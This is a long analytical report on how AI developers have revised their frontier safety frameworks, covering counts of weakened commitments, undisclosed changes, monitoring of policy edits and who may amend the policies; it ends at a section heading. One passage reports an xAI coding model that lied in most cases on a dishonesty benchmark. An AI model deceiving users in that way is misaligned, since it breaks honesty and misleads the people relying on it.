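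OpenAI wrote on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that structured safety documentation "should be required" before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would be a larger change than stricter security for Astra. Under the Preparedness Framework, the strongest requirements begin when a model reaches a threshold, so a disagreement over test results can delay them. A rule for every frontier run would apply even if OpenAI thought the model was below all its thresholds.

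OpenAI's proposal said "should" rather than "will", which gave the company discretion. The company also called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", saying that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A brief document might therefore be enough to let a run continue. By 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. The promise had become firmer in less than two months because OpenAI now described a current practice, although how good the documents are still matters more than whether they exist.

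As of late November 2026, the latest known version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In its September post, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its safety case practices. None of the promises it made after July has visibly entered the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework dates from May, before the attack, so it doesn't include them either.

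In its November post, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This wording does not guarantee that either body will take part in the safety reviews between stages. When a new version of the framework appears, it will be stricter than the post on this point if it requires both to take part.

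### Duties to act, duties to report, and goals

The table sorts the main changes by what they require. Under a duty to act, the developer must take a safety measure or get someone's approval. Under a duty to report, it must tell others something. A goal is a target it may miss without breaking a promise.

| Change | What the developer could decline to do before | Kind | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
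| Google DeepMind: safety cases for some internal models | Review a safety case before large-scale internal use | Duty to act | Framework |
| Meta: stronger evidence for mitigations | Show that mitigations withstand attacks | Duty to act | Framework |
| Anthropic: thresholds in version 2.1 | Check for substantial help to state weapons programs | Duty to act | Framework, until February 2026 |
| Anthropic: Trust's approval of reviewers | Choose reviewers whom the Trust accepts | Duty to act | Framework |
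| Anthropic: Risk Reports | Publish regular assessments of overall risk | Duty to report | Framework |
| Anthropic: progress on the Roadmap | Publish safety goals and disclose missed ones | Duty to report | Framework |
| Anthropic: Roadmap targets | Meet them, which it may still fail to do | Goal | Companion document |
| OpenAI: reviews between stages | Hold a model back until it passes a safety review | Duty to act | Blog post |
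| OpenAI: safety cases as rigorous as in aviation | Reach that standard, which it may still fail to do | Goal | Blog post |

Anthropic's largest additions since 2025 are mostly reporting requirements, which can still affect what the company does. If Anthropic published a Risk Report admitting that its security was too weak for its most capable model, its staff could object, the Trust could request an outside review, and officials could demand an explanation. But Anthropic could keep using the model in the meantime, unless one of its remaining promises to delay applied.

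## Have frameworks become weaker or stronger overall?

Most revisions tighten some promises and weaken others, so selected examples can make frameworks look either stronger or weaker. Judging the overall direction requires counting or scoring everything in whole documents. Researchers have tried both methods, and their results are easy to misread as contradictory.

### Two hypotheses about revisions

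Frameworks might only become stronger over time, because developers learn more about the risks with each generation of models and add tests and safeguards in response. Developers may also find it embarrassing to withdraw a public promise.

Alternatively, frameworks may weaken over time. A promise to pause hardly constrains a developer while the models it covers are years away. Once the developer is about to build such a model, the promise could delay a release, which gives the developer a reason to loosen it first.

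The strict form of the ratchet hypothesis predicts that no revision weakens any part of a framework. A milder form predicts only that tightenings outnumber weakenings. The erosion hypothesis predicts more weakenings than tightenings, mostly in promises that are about to restrict the developer. Developers may still add many new promises under this hypothesis, as long as those promises are easy to keep.

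Frameworks could weaken suddenly or gradually. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that comparisons with competitors could let a single defector lead many others to lower their protections at once, or let small increases in risk add up unnoticed. If the collapse were sudden, the record would show several companies weakening their frameworks soon after one did, whereas gradual erosion would show up as frameworks losing protections in one revision after another.

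### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve developers, including files that a developer had replaced without changing the version label. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, using the same procedure for each:

1. List every commitment in the earlier version.
2. Find the passage in the later version that covers the same subject, even if the developer has moved or reworded it.
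3. Record whether the developer retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or in a list of non-binding recommendations.
4. Search the later version for commitments with no counterpart in the earlier one, and record them as added.

The dataset contains 710 coded commitments. The main measure of whether frameworks became weaker or stronger covers only commitments from the earlier versions, so it leaves out newly added commitments. Zhu found 306 material changes to these earlier commitments, of which 230, or 75 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 70 to 80 percent), weakened, removed or relocated them.

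In the table, "weakened" includes removals and relocations. The last column is arithmetic from Zhu's counts and treats every addition as a tightening.

| Revision | Weakened | Tightened | Added | Weakened, as a share of changes to existing commitments | Weakened, as a share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% | 59% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% | 65% |
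| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 71% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 74% | 53% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% | 22% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% | 14% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% | 43% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% | 46% |
| xAI, first to second draft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63% | 50% |
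| xAI August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25% | 11% |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% | 55% |
| All twelve | 230 | 77 | 173 | 75% | 48% |

The tightenings add up to 77 rather than 76 because the paper's tables differ by one change for Google DeepMind's version 3.0. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

Every revision weakened at least one commitment, so the strict ratchet hypothesis is false. The evidence also counts against the milder form, since weakenings outnumbered tightenings in nine of the twelve revisions. By subtraction, developers left about 230 existing commitments materially unchanged. An existing commitment was therefore about as likely to be weakened as to stay the same, and about three times as likely to be weakened as tightened.

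Developers usually weakened commitments rather than removing them. In the eight revisions that came with some public account of the changes, Zhu coded 148 commitments as weakened, 31 as removed and 8 as relocated.

### Whether to count additions

If each of the 173 additions counts as a tightening, the share of weakenings falls sharply, to about 48 percent (230 of 480 material changes), and only six of the twelve revisions have a weakening majority. This share also depends heavily on which companies are included. It rises to 55 percent without Meta, which made a third of the additions, and falls to 40 percent without Anthropic.

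Leaving out additions can make a framework look worse than it is. If a developer drops a poor test for cyberattacks and adds a better safeguard on a different subject, the dropped test counts as a removal, but the new safeguard counts as an addition and does not affect the 75 percent.

Counting every addition as a tightening can make a framework look better than it is, because a new promise may be loose or may describe something the company already does. Zhu also warns that the number of additions for Naver is too high, because the 2024 version is publicly available in English only as a summary. The summary may have left out some of the commitments counted as new.

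The 75 percent figure describes what happened to promises that developers had already made, while the 48 percent figure is a crude measure of how the whole document changed. The first is a better guide to whether a developer's current promises will survive the next revision, since a company can add new promises without making the old ones more durable.

### How far to trust the 75 percent

Zhu counts the 54 mixed changes as weakenings. Without them, weakenings fall to 70 percent of the changes to existing commitments. If all 54 counted as tightenings, the share would still be about 58 percent. Excluding the eight relocations leaves the share at 75 percent.

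The confidence interval is probably too narrow. It treats the 306 changes as independent, but a developer makes dozens of changes at once, often for the same reason. Two Anthropic revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings. When Zhu left out each company in turn, the share of changes that were weakenings stayed between 67 and 78 percent. Weighting the twelve revisions equally gives an average of 69 percent.

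Twelve revisions are also a small sample. If each were equally likely to lean towards weakening or strengthening, nine or more would lean towards weakening about 7 percent of the time. The record is strong evidence that these revisions weakened more existing promises than they tightened, but it is a less reliable basis for predicting the next one.

The main count leaves out seven of the nineteen revisions between labelled versions, six by Anthropic and one by Google DeepMind. Among the omitted Anthropic revisions, version 2.1 added thresholds and version 2.2 narrowed the security standard, so it isn't clear which way the omitted revisions would move the total. Zhu later traced one of the seven, Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found four weakenings, one addition and no tightenings. Including it would leave the overall share at about 75 percent.

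A more serious limitation is that Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model first coded the changes using written rules, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed cases and a sample of the rest. To check the results, Zhu had the model repeat the work three times without seeing the earlier codes. Two other Claude models also coded a sample of 50 commitments.

The models' codes for what had happened to each commitment agreed closely. The three repeat runs scored 0.90 to 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two other models each scored 0.92 against Zhu's final codes. On that sample, the share of weakenings was 77 and 78 percent under their codes and 85 percent under Zhu's. A different coder might lower the headline figure by several points, but weakenings would probably still be the majority.

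Agreement of this kind shows that the rules are clear enough for different models to apply in the same way, but not that the rules are right or that lawyers would read the documents as the models did. The models may share blind spots, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. The paper is a preprint, but other researchers can redo the work from the released coding sheet.

The models' codes agreed much less on whether a company had announced a change. On the hardest cases, the other two models' agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. This disagreement affects estimates of how many changes were unannounced, but not the count of weakenings.

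### Scoring frameworks instead of counting changes

Another way to see whether a framework has become stronger or weaker is to compare its scores before and after a revision. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against standards from other industries, using 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. They gave each framework between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than discretionary ones.

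Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues later revised their paper to mention version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic's score is still for version 2.2.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and Stelling and colleagues recorded scores that fell as a result. xAI lost points on independent checks of its safeguards and evaluations, external audits, procedures for escalating problems, and sharing information with outsiders. Google DeepMind lost points on defining its thresholds and risk tolerance, monitoring whether its safeguards work, and internal challenge to its decisions. In the last case, it had replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function".

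These results support Zhu's finding that both revisions weakened existing commitments. They can't show whether either framework became worse overall, because the published comparison lists only the criteria on which scores fell and doesn't give the scores before and after.

Scores and counts of changes can also lead to different conclusions. The table compares the five developers that appear in both studies and in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded companies on evidence available up to 3 June. The first column combines each developer's revisions in Zhu's count, excluding additions.

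| Developer | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them | Stelling and colleagues' score | Index grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 88% | 34% | B− |
| xAI | 65% | 16% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 59% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 46% | 21% | C− |

The two developers with the highest scores also have the highest shares of weakenings. This can happen because a developer that starts with many firm promises has more to weaken, and can still have a better framework than its competitors afterwards. If a company's framework contained almost no promises, its revisions might all be improvements.

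The same edits also count differently under each method. Google DeepMind removed a list of what its monitoring of released models would draw on, and it stopped promising to update safety cases through red-teaming. Counting the changes gives two weakenings, but Stelling and colleagues recorded both as lowering the same score. Changes that fall outside a rubric's criteria also don't affect the scores, and a framework that already scores zero on a criterion can't lose more points there.

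On the other hand, frameworks earn credit for additions under a rubric. Stelling and colleagues praised Google DeepMind as the only developer to cover all four kinds of risk they suggested, including harmful manipulation, which it added in version 3.0. The 75 percent doesn't include that addition.

Every rubric depends on what its designers value. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta committed to more explicit threat modeling, whereas the index put Google DeepMind ahead. Mistral, which came last in the index, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the approach penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

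The Future of Life Institute also compared companies' overall grades with those from winter 2025. Meta's rose from D to D+, OpenAI's fell from C+ to C, xAI's fell from D to F, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's did not change. These grades are weak evidence about revisions because they cover much more than frameworks, including safety incidents and lobbying. The index's written findings are more useful. According to them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, but also published fuller frameworks.

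### Did promises weaken when they began to bind?

A fuller framework with a weaker pause promise fits the erosion hypothesis, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies were correcting early mistakes. Timing helps distinguish the two, because erosion becomes more plausible if a company loosens a promise just as a model is about to trigger it.

xAI provides a striking example. Its draft framework from February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. In August, xAI published its final framework without those thresholds. The company might have had good reasons to drop them, and a draft isn't a binding policy, but the thresholds disappeared at about the time they would have started to matter.

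Anthropic similarly narrowed its insider security standard days before launching a model under that standard, and replaced its AI research threshold just as it was struggling to rule out having crossed the threshold. These cases show that erosion is a serious possibility, though critics are more likely to notice changes with suspicious timing than promises that companies weakened long before they mattered. Zhu's data can't correct for this because it doesn't record how close each developer was to having to act on a promise.

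The count also does not show weakening getting faster. Weakenings made up 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments in versions published before 2026 and 72 percent in versions published since. The difference is small, and it depends on which companies happened to revise their frameworks in each period.

There is no clear sign of a sudden collapse either. After Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February 2026, the next other developers in Zhu's study to revise their frameworks were Google DeepMind and Meta, which both tightened more existing commitments than they weakened in their April revisions. xAI's revision in June and Naver's in July had a higher proportion of weakenings, but xAI had also weakened more than it tightened a year earlier. Companies may take months to rewrite a framework, so the April revisions might not reflect any reaction to Anthropic.

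Promises to hold back a dangerous model fit the gradual version better. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, and Google DeepMind first allowed comparisons with competitors to inform its deployment decisions in September 2025. Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, and Meta relaxed its rule for high-risk models in April 2026. A count of all commitments can easily hide this pattern because these changes are few and it weights all changes equally.

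### Ten additions and one lost promise

Zhu gives every commitment equal weight. Microsoft lengthened the interval for discussing improvements to its framework from six months to twelve, and Anthropic removed its promise to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them. Each change counted as one weakening, though few people would consider them equally important.

Suppose a developer removes its promise to pause training when its safeguards are inadequate. In the same revision, it adds ten minor promises, such as publishing a contact address for safety concerns and giving staff an annual refresher course. Suppose also that each minor promise is worth 1, and the pause promise is worth 100 times the chance that the developer would keep it.

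| Way of judging the revision | Result |
|---|---|
| Count changes to existing commitments only | 1 of 1 is a weakening, or 100% |
| Count additions as tightenings | 1 of 11 is a weakening, or 9% |
| Weigh the changes, with a 30% chance that the developer would have paused | 10 gained, 30 lost: weaker overall |
| Weigh the changes, with a 5% chance that the developer would have paused | 10 gained, 5 lost: stronger overall |

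The text of the revision is the same in every row. The first two results differ only because of a rule about additions, and the last two only because of a judgment about how the company would have behaved. Researchers can't make that judgment by counting more carefully. They could use Zhu's coding sheet to assign weights, but they would have to defend each one and would probably disagree most about the most important promises.

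Zhu counted 60 material changes to existing commitments in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and classified 56 of them as weakenings. Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the revision, especially to the loss of the promise to pause, but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the promise was worth less than it appeared. They also valued the new Risk Reports and Roadmap, and pointed out that Anthropic had weakened its promises about future protections without lowering the protections already in place.

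Williams and Freund wrote that the revision's net effect would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. Someone who had expected Anthropic to keep its promise to pause could accept all their facts and still conclude that the policy had become much weaker.

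## How much of a revision can readers learn from the company's own account?

Williams and Freund changed their view of Anthropic's version 3.0 as they studied it, but few people have time to compare two long policies line by line. Most readers depend on the developer's own account of a revision, which may be very brief. Zhu checked each material change against these accounts to measure how much they leave out.

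### Four kinds of account

Zhu found that Anthropic published redlines with five revisions of its RSP, and no other developer has published any. A redline marks every deletion and insertion, but readers have to work out which edits matter. The one for version 3.1 marks 15 passages. Six are editorial, such as the new date, and the other nine produce five material changes.

Developers published an itemised changelog, which lists individual changes, with each of six revisions. Meta's changelog, for example, gives both the old and the new rule for high-risk models, so readers could learn of that change without opening the framework. However, the developer chooses what to list and how to describe it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (November 2026), the blogger thezvi himself compared two versions of the Model Spec, which is separate from OpenAI's safety framework and sets out how its models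 should behave. He found that "love humanity" and "be curious" had lost their own sections. OpenAI had labelled the change as deleting style guidance, and thezvi objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

Four revisions came with a narrative account, which describes the changes in prose, usually in an announcement post. In its post on version 3.0 of its framework, for example, Google DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but did not mention that it had dropped the figure "2x" from one of them.

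The last four revisions, all by xAI, came with no account of what had changed. Readers had to find each old file and compare it with the new one to identify the 88 material changes across the four revisions.

### The silent revision rate

For each change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There are three possible answers:

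- The change is *announced* if the reader would learn both. A general description is enough if it gives the direction and is specific enough to locate the commitments. Meta's line about high-risk models qualifies.
- It is *partly announced* if the developer mentions the subject but not the direction or substance. When Microsoft doubled the interval between discussions of its framework, it called this "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" in its changelog, so readers could not tell whether the discussions would become more or less frequent.
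- It is *silent* if the developer published an account that does not point to the change at all. OpenAI's footnote on fine-tuned models is one example.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that are silent. Partly announced changes count as silent on the strict reading but not on the lenient one.

OpenAI made 42 material changes between the beta version of its Preparedness Framework and version 2. It announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The unannounced share is 57 percent (24 of 42) under a strict count, which includes the partly announced changes, and 24 percent (10 of 42) under a lenient count, which leaves them out.

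The table gives the same figures for every revision that Zhu traced and that came with a changelog or narrative account.

| Revision | Form | Words in the account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 4,710 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 14,274 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
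| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 1,971 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 863 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 358 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 1,353 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 291 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 2,139 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
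| All eight | | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Across the eight revisions, 64 percent of changes count as silent on the strict reading (95 percent confidence interval, 59 to 69 percent) and 30 percent on the lenient one (26 to 35 percent). Readers could therefore learn about roughly a third of the changes from the developer, get a hint of another third, and learn nothing about the rest.

These totals exclude xAI, which has no rate because it publishes no account of its changes. If xAI's 88 changes counted as silent, the rates would rise to 71 and 43 percent. The totals also exclude Anthropic's redlined revisions, which have a rate of zero by definition and would lower the figures.

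The rate also depends on what counts as one change. If a developer loosens three promises in one section and mentions only one of them, it has made two silent changes, although a reader of its account would know to look at that section. When Zhu counted whole sections, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the rates fell to 49 and 20 percent.

A high rate of silent changes is not always bad for the public, because some of those changes add promises, and readers lose little if a developer forgets to mention a new promise. Only about half of the changes that are silent on the strict reading (130 of 252) weaken a commitment.

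Outsiders can still find changes that a company doesn't mention, because the new text is public. OpenAI released version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025. By the next day, Fortune (2025) had reported an objection from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the document.

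OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "a sharper focus" and "stronger requirements", whereas Zhu classified 30 of the 32 changes to existing commitments as weakenings. Zhu's count doesn't make OpenAI's description false. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical newsletter post, called the new version clearly better than the old one, partly because it gave more attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But the post also called it underspecified and "totally inadequate". Someone who read only OpenAI's announcement would have had no reason to expect these criticisms.

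### Do developers mention weakenings less often?

On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings are silent (130 of 187), compared with 62 percent of additions and 52 percent of tightenings (28 of 54). The odds that a weakening is silent are about twice the odds for a tightening. If weakenings and tightenings were equally likely to be silent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.022).

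On the lenient reading, developers fail to mention weakenings about as often as tightenings (33 percent against 30 percent, odds ratio 1.15, p = 0.74). The difference on the strict reading comes from partly announced changes, which make up 37 percent of weakenings but only 22 percent of tightenings. Developers mention the subject of a promise about as often when they weaken it as when they tighten it, but they are less likely to make clear whether the promise became weaker or stronger when they weaken it.

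This finding would be important, but it isn't secure, because it depends on the codes that the AI coders agreed on least. The two models that checked a sample matched Zhu 94 percent of the time on whether a change was silent, but only 76 percent of the time when all three possible answers were counted separately. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether a change was fully or only partly announced.

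The result also depends heavily on one company. Google DeepMind did not fully announce any of the 23 commitments it weakened in its two traced revisions, but it announced 11 of the 17 it tightened. Without Google DeepMind, the strict rates are 65 percent for weakenings and 59 percent for tightenings, so the gap shrinks from 18 points to 6. Zhu notes in support of the finding that weakenings were silent more often than tightenings in seven of the eight revisions, all except Anthropic's first. But several of those comparisons involve only two to four tightenings, and the test treats changes that a developer made together as independent.

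The lenient rate has a different weakness, which is that it changed more when Zhu re-examined the disputed codes. It was 53 percent before Zhu moved many changes from silent to partly announced, while the strict rate only fell from 67 to 64 percent. The strict rate is therefore the more stable measure of how much developers leave out, even though the comparison of weakenings and tightenings is fragile.

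Eight revisions are too few to show that readers learn more from itemised accounts than from narrative ones. On the strict reading, narrative accounts omit 70 percent of changes and itemised accounts omit 61 percent. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Zhu worked out all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions "narrative". In 13 percent of them, the gap was at least as large as the real one.

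### Anthropic's longest explanation

Anthropic discloses a lot about its revisions, but even its long explanations can omit a lot. It published redlines showing the changes in five of its eight revisions (Zhu's main text gives the total as seven, but the appendix lists eight). It did not publish one for version 3.0, the revision with the most material changes.

A redline might not have helped readers much, because Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and nearly every line would have been marked. Anyone can also make a similar comparison from the two public files. A list of the old promises and what had happened to each would have been more useful. Anthropic already does something like this for its Roadmap, on a page of former goals that gives the original wording of each goal it has completed or meaningfully changed, with its status and the date it was removed.

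For version 3.0, Anthropic instead published an explanation of more than 14,000 words, by far the longest of the eight. It identifies 28 of the 86 changes. Google DeepMind's changelog for version 3.1 has 358 words and identifies 14 of 27. Microsoft's is even shorter and identifies only 3 of 21. Across the eight revisions, the length of an account is only weakly related to the strict rate of silent changes (the rank correlation is −0.24, where −1 would mean that a longer account always left a smaller share silent).

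Zhu found a stronger correlation (−0.58) with the number of separate items a developer lists, and concludes that listing changes matters more than writing at length. This is plausible, but the data barely support it. With only eight revisions, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, and it shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes they have to cover.

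Anthropic's 2026 explanation still deserves credit for making the most important change clear. The company said openly that it was loosening its unilateral commitments and explained why at length, so journalists could report the change plainly, as in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. When Anthropic first weakened the promise to pause, in October 2024, none of the eleven items in its changelog identified that change. The 2024 account has a better silent revision rate, 56 percent against 67 percent in 2026, but a reader who cared mainly about the promise to pause would have learned much more from the 2026 account.

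Readers can't learn everything that changed from the reasons a company gives, though. Someone who read the entire explanation of version 3.0 could still have believed that Anthropic kept a list of dangerous abilities to investigate, including cyber operations, or that the plans for security audits were still in the RSP. Even some changes that Zhu counts as announced would have been hard to identify. Zhu accepts Anthropic's statement that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" as announcing that the company had dropped its promise to delete model weights. A reader could reasonably have guessed that some strict promises were gone without realizing that this was one of them.

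The entry for version 3.0 on the policy's web page was much less informative than the long explanation. In the web page entry, Anthropic called the revision a comprehensive rewrite, linked to its reasoning, and named only the new Roadmaps and Risk Reports. It wrote more about version 3.1, which it described as two minor updates and some edits "for style and clarity".

A redline can also reveal changes that a company's prose leaves out. On a strict reading, Anthropic's two prose accounts of version 3.1 don't mention two of its five material changes, one to how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports and the other to which internal models a Risk Report has to cover. The redline shows both, but readers have to work out for themselves whether each promise became stronger or weaker.

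Readers may also have to look in several places. Anthropic shows changes to the RSP on the web page, in the policy's changelog and in the redlines. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on recent changes, covering two thresholds, redactions and the review of Risk Reports. Zhu's measure does not count explanations that employees publish in a personal capacity, so the rate can understate what a determined reader could find out.

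### Files replaced under the same label

All of these accounts accompany a new version. A developer can also replace a file without changing the version number, and readers may then not know that anything has changed. Zhu found nine such replacements, by seven developers. Most were harmless. OpenAI fixed punctuation, Microsoft repaired broken text, and Google DeepMind corrected a link and added a page recording the correction.

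Only Meta's replacement, in March 2025, made material changes, including the deletion that narrowed the framework's scope. The copy of version 1.1 available in February required Meta to assess a new model as capable as the best existing one. A reader of the April copy, also labelled version 1.1, could conclude that the framework didn't apply to such a model. Two people could therefore quote version 1.1 correctly and still disagree about whether Meta was keeping its promises.

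The same replacement changed Meta's rule for withholding a model. The February file referred to a model that gives significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome", and the March file changed that phrase to "a threat scenario". This could make the rule stricter or looser, depending on which scenarios Meta has defined. Meta published no account of either change.

Meta revised its framework without changing the label, which suggested to readers that nothing was different. This was a more serious failure of disclosure than an incomplete changelog. When OpenAI issued version 2, readers could at least tell from the new number that they should look for differences.

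### How outsiders find the edits

A replacement like Meta's can be detected only if someone kept the old file. Zhu took many of the older files from the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, and computed a hash for each one, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash, so two files with the same name but different hashes have different contents.

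ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial monitor, automates this check. It recorded one hash for Meta's framework page on the afternoon of 6 July 2026 and a different one just after midnight on 8 July, so the page must have changed within those 33 hours. But a changed hash doesn't show whether an edit weakened a promise or added an advertisement, so a person or another program has to review the changes. For example, an edit that ConductAtlas logged on 29 July replaced links to Meta's company news and did not change the framework's policies.

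The best-known monitor is the AI Policy Watchtower, run by the nonprofit Midas Project. It records changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. In early March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed several voluntary commitments from its transparency hub, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The commitments, made in 2023 with the Biden administration, covered sharing information about AI risks and researching bias and discrimination. Anthropic appears to have given no notice of the removal.

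Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark later said the company still intended to honor the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The commitments were on a web page, not in the RSP, so the edit did not weaken Anthropic's framework. But the case shows why monitoring is useful even when an edit has an innocent explanation, because Clark clarified the company's position only after outsiders noticed the missing text.

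The Watchtower also tracks violations. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes how xAI published its limit on dishonesty in August 2025 and a week later released a coding model that lied in 71.9 percent of cases on the same benchmark, well over the limit. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher uses such cases to argue for stronger laws. A group with that aim will naturally highlight bad cases, but readers can check each comparison.

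Monitors can compare only the texts that someone has saved, so they cannot check the compliance documents that Anthropic withdrew unless copies turn up.

### Two explanations for the silence

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organizations. The first comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Vaughan argued that when an organization divides work among specialists, no one sees all the ways it has departed from its own rules. Similarly, a security team might rewrite one section of a framework and a policy team another, and the person who writes the changelog might record the main themes but miss much of the detail.

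The second explanation is that companies present themselves favorably. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and later Nils Brunsson, described organizations whose public image is only loosely connected to what they do. Such an organization would naturally talk more about the promises it adds than the ones it weakens.

Zhu argues that specialisation explains why accounts are incomplete, but not why weakenings are silent more often than tightenings, a difference that self-presentation would predict. However, that difference is fragile, and other results fit specialisation better. Rules about what a developer must do after a given test result are among the most embarrassing to loosen, yet only 53 percent of changes to them are silent on the strict reading, compared with 78 percent of changes to internal governance. OpenAI listed its competitor clause in its changelog, and Meta listed its new rule for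 high-risk models. This pattern would be expected if the people who write changelogs remember big decisions and overlook procedural ones. Zhu did not test the differences between subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Both explanations could apply to the same company. Specialisation could explain the changes nobody mentioned, while self-presentation could explain vague words such as "sharpened" and "adjusting".

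A changelog can play down or omit a change without anyone meaning to hide it. Its writer may be proud of a new reporting system and give it most of the space, or may think a footnote is too minor to list. But someone who deliberately left out an awkward change would produce the same changelog. Outsiders would need earlier drafts or testimony from the people who wrote it to tell these cases apart.

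## Who can change a framework, and by what procedure?

Outsiders may never learn why a developer left a change out of its changelog, but they can ask whose agreement the change needed. A commitment that one executive can remove alone is weaker than an identically worded one that others must agree to remove.

### Anthropic's amendment rule

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog. Version 3.0 had the same rule. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a statement on the first RSP, the board already had to approve changes after consulting the Trust.

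The table compares amendments with other decisions Anthropic makes under version 3.4. "Not stated" means the policy has no rule on the point.

| Decision | Who proposes or drafts it | Who approves it | The Trust's part | What Anthropic must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Gives advice | The new text by its effective date, with a changelog entry |
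| Approving an ordinary Risk Report | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the report after approval | A redacted report |
| Approving a Risk Report in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role | Internal experts | Board and Trust | Must approve | A redacted report |
| Changing a Roadmap goal | Not stated | Not stated | Receives the Roadmap | A redacted Roadmap, with changes discussed in a Risk Report |

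The amendment rule does not require advance notice to the public, so Anthropic could publish a new version and apply it the same day. The rule also does not require Anthropic to publish the Trust's advice, so if the board approved a change over the Trust's objection, readers of the changelog might never know.

Unusually, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposes changes to the policy, oversees how staff carry it out, approves decisions about models and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The board is the main check on the officer's changes to the policy's text, but it has no routine vote on how the officer interprets that text.

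### Can the Long-Term Benefit Trust block a change?

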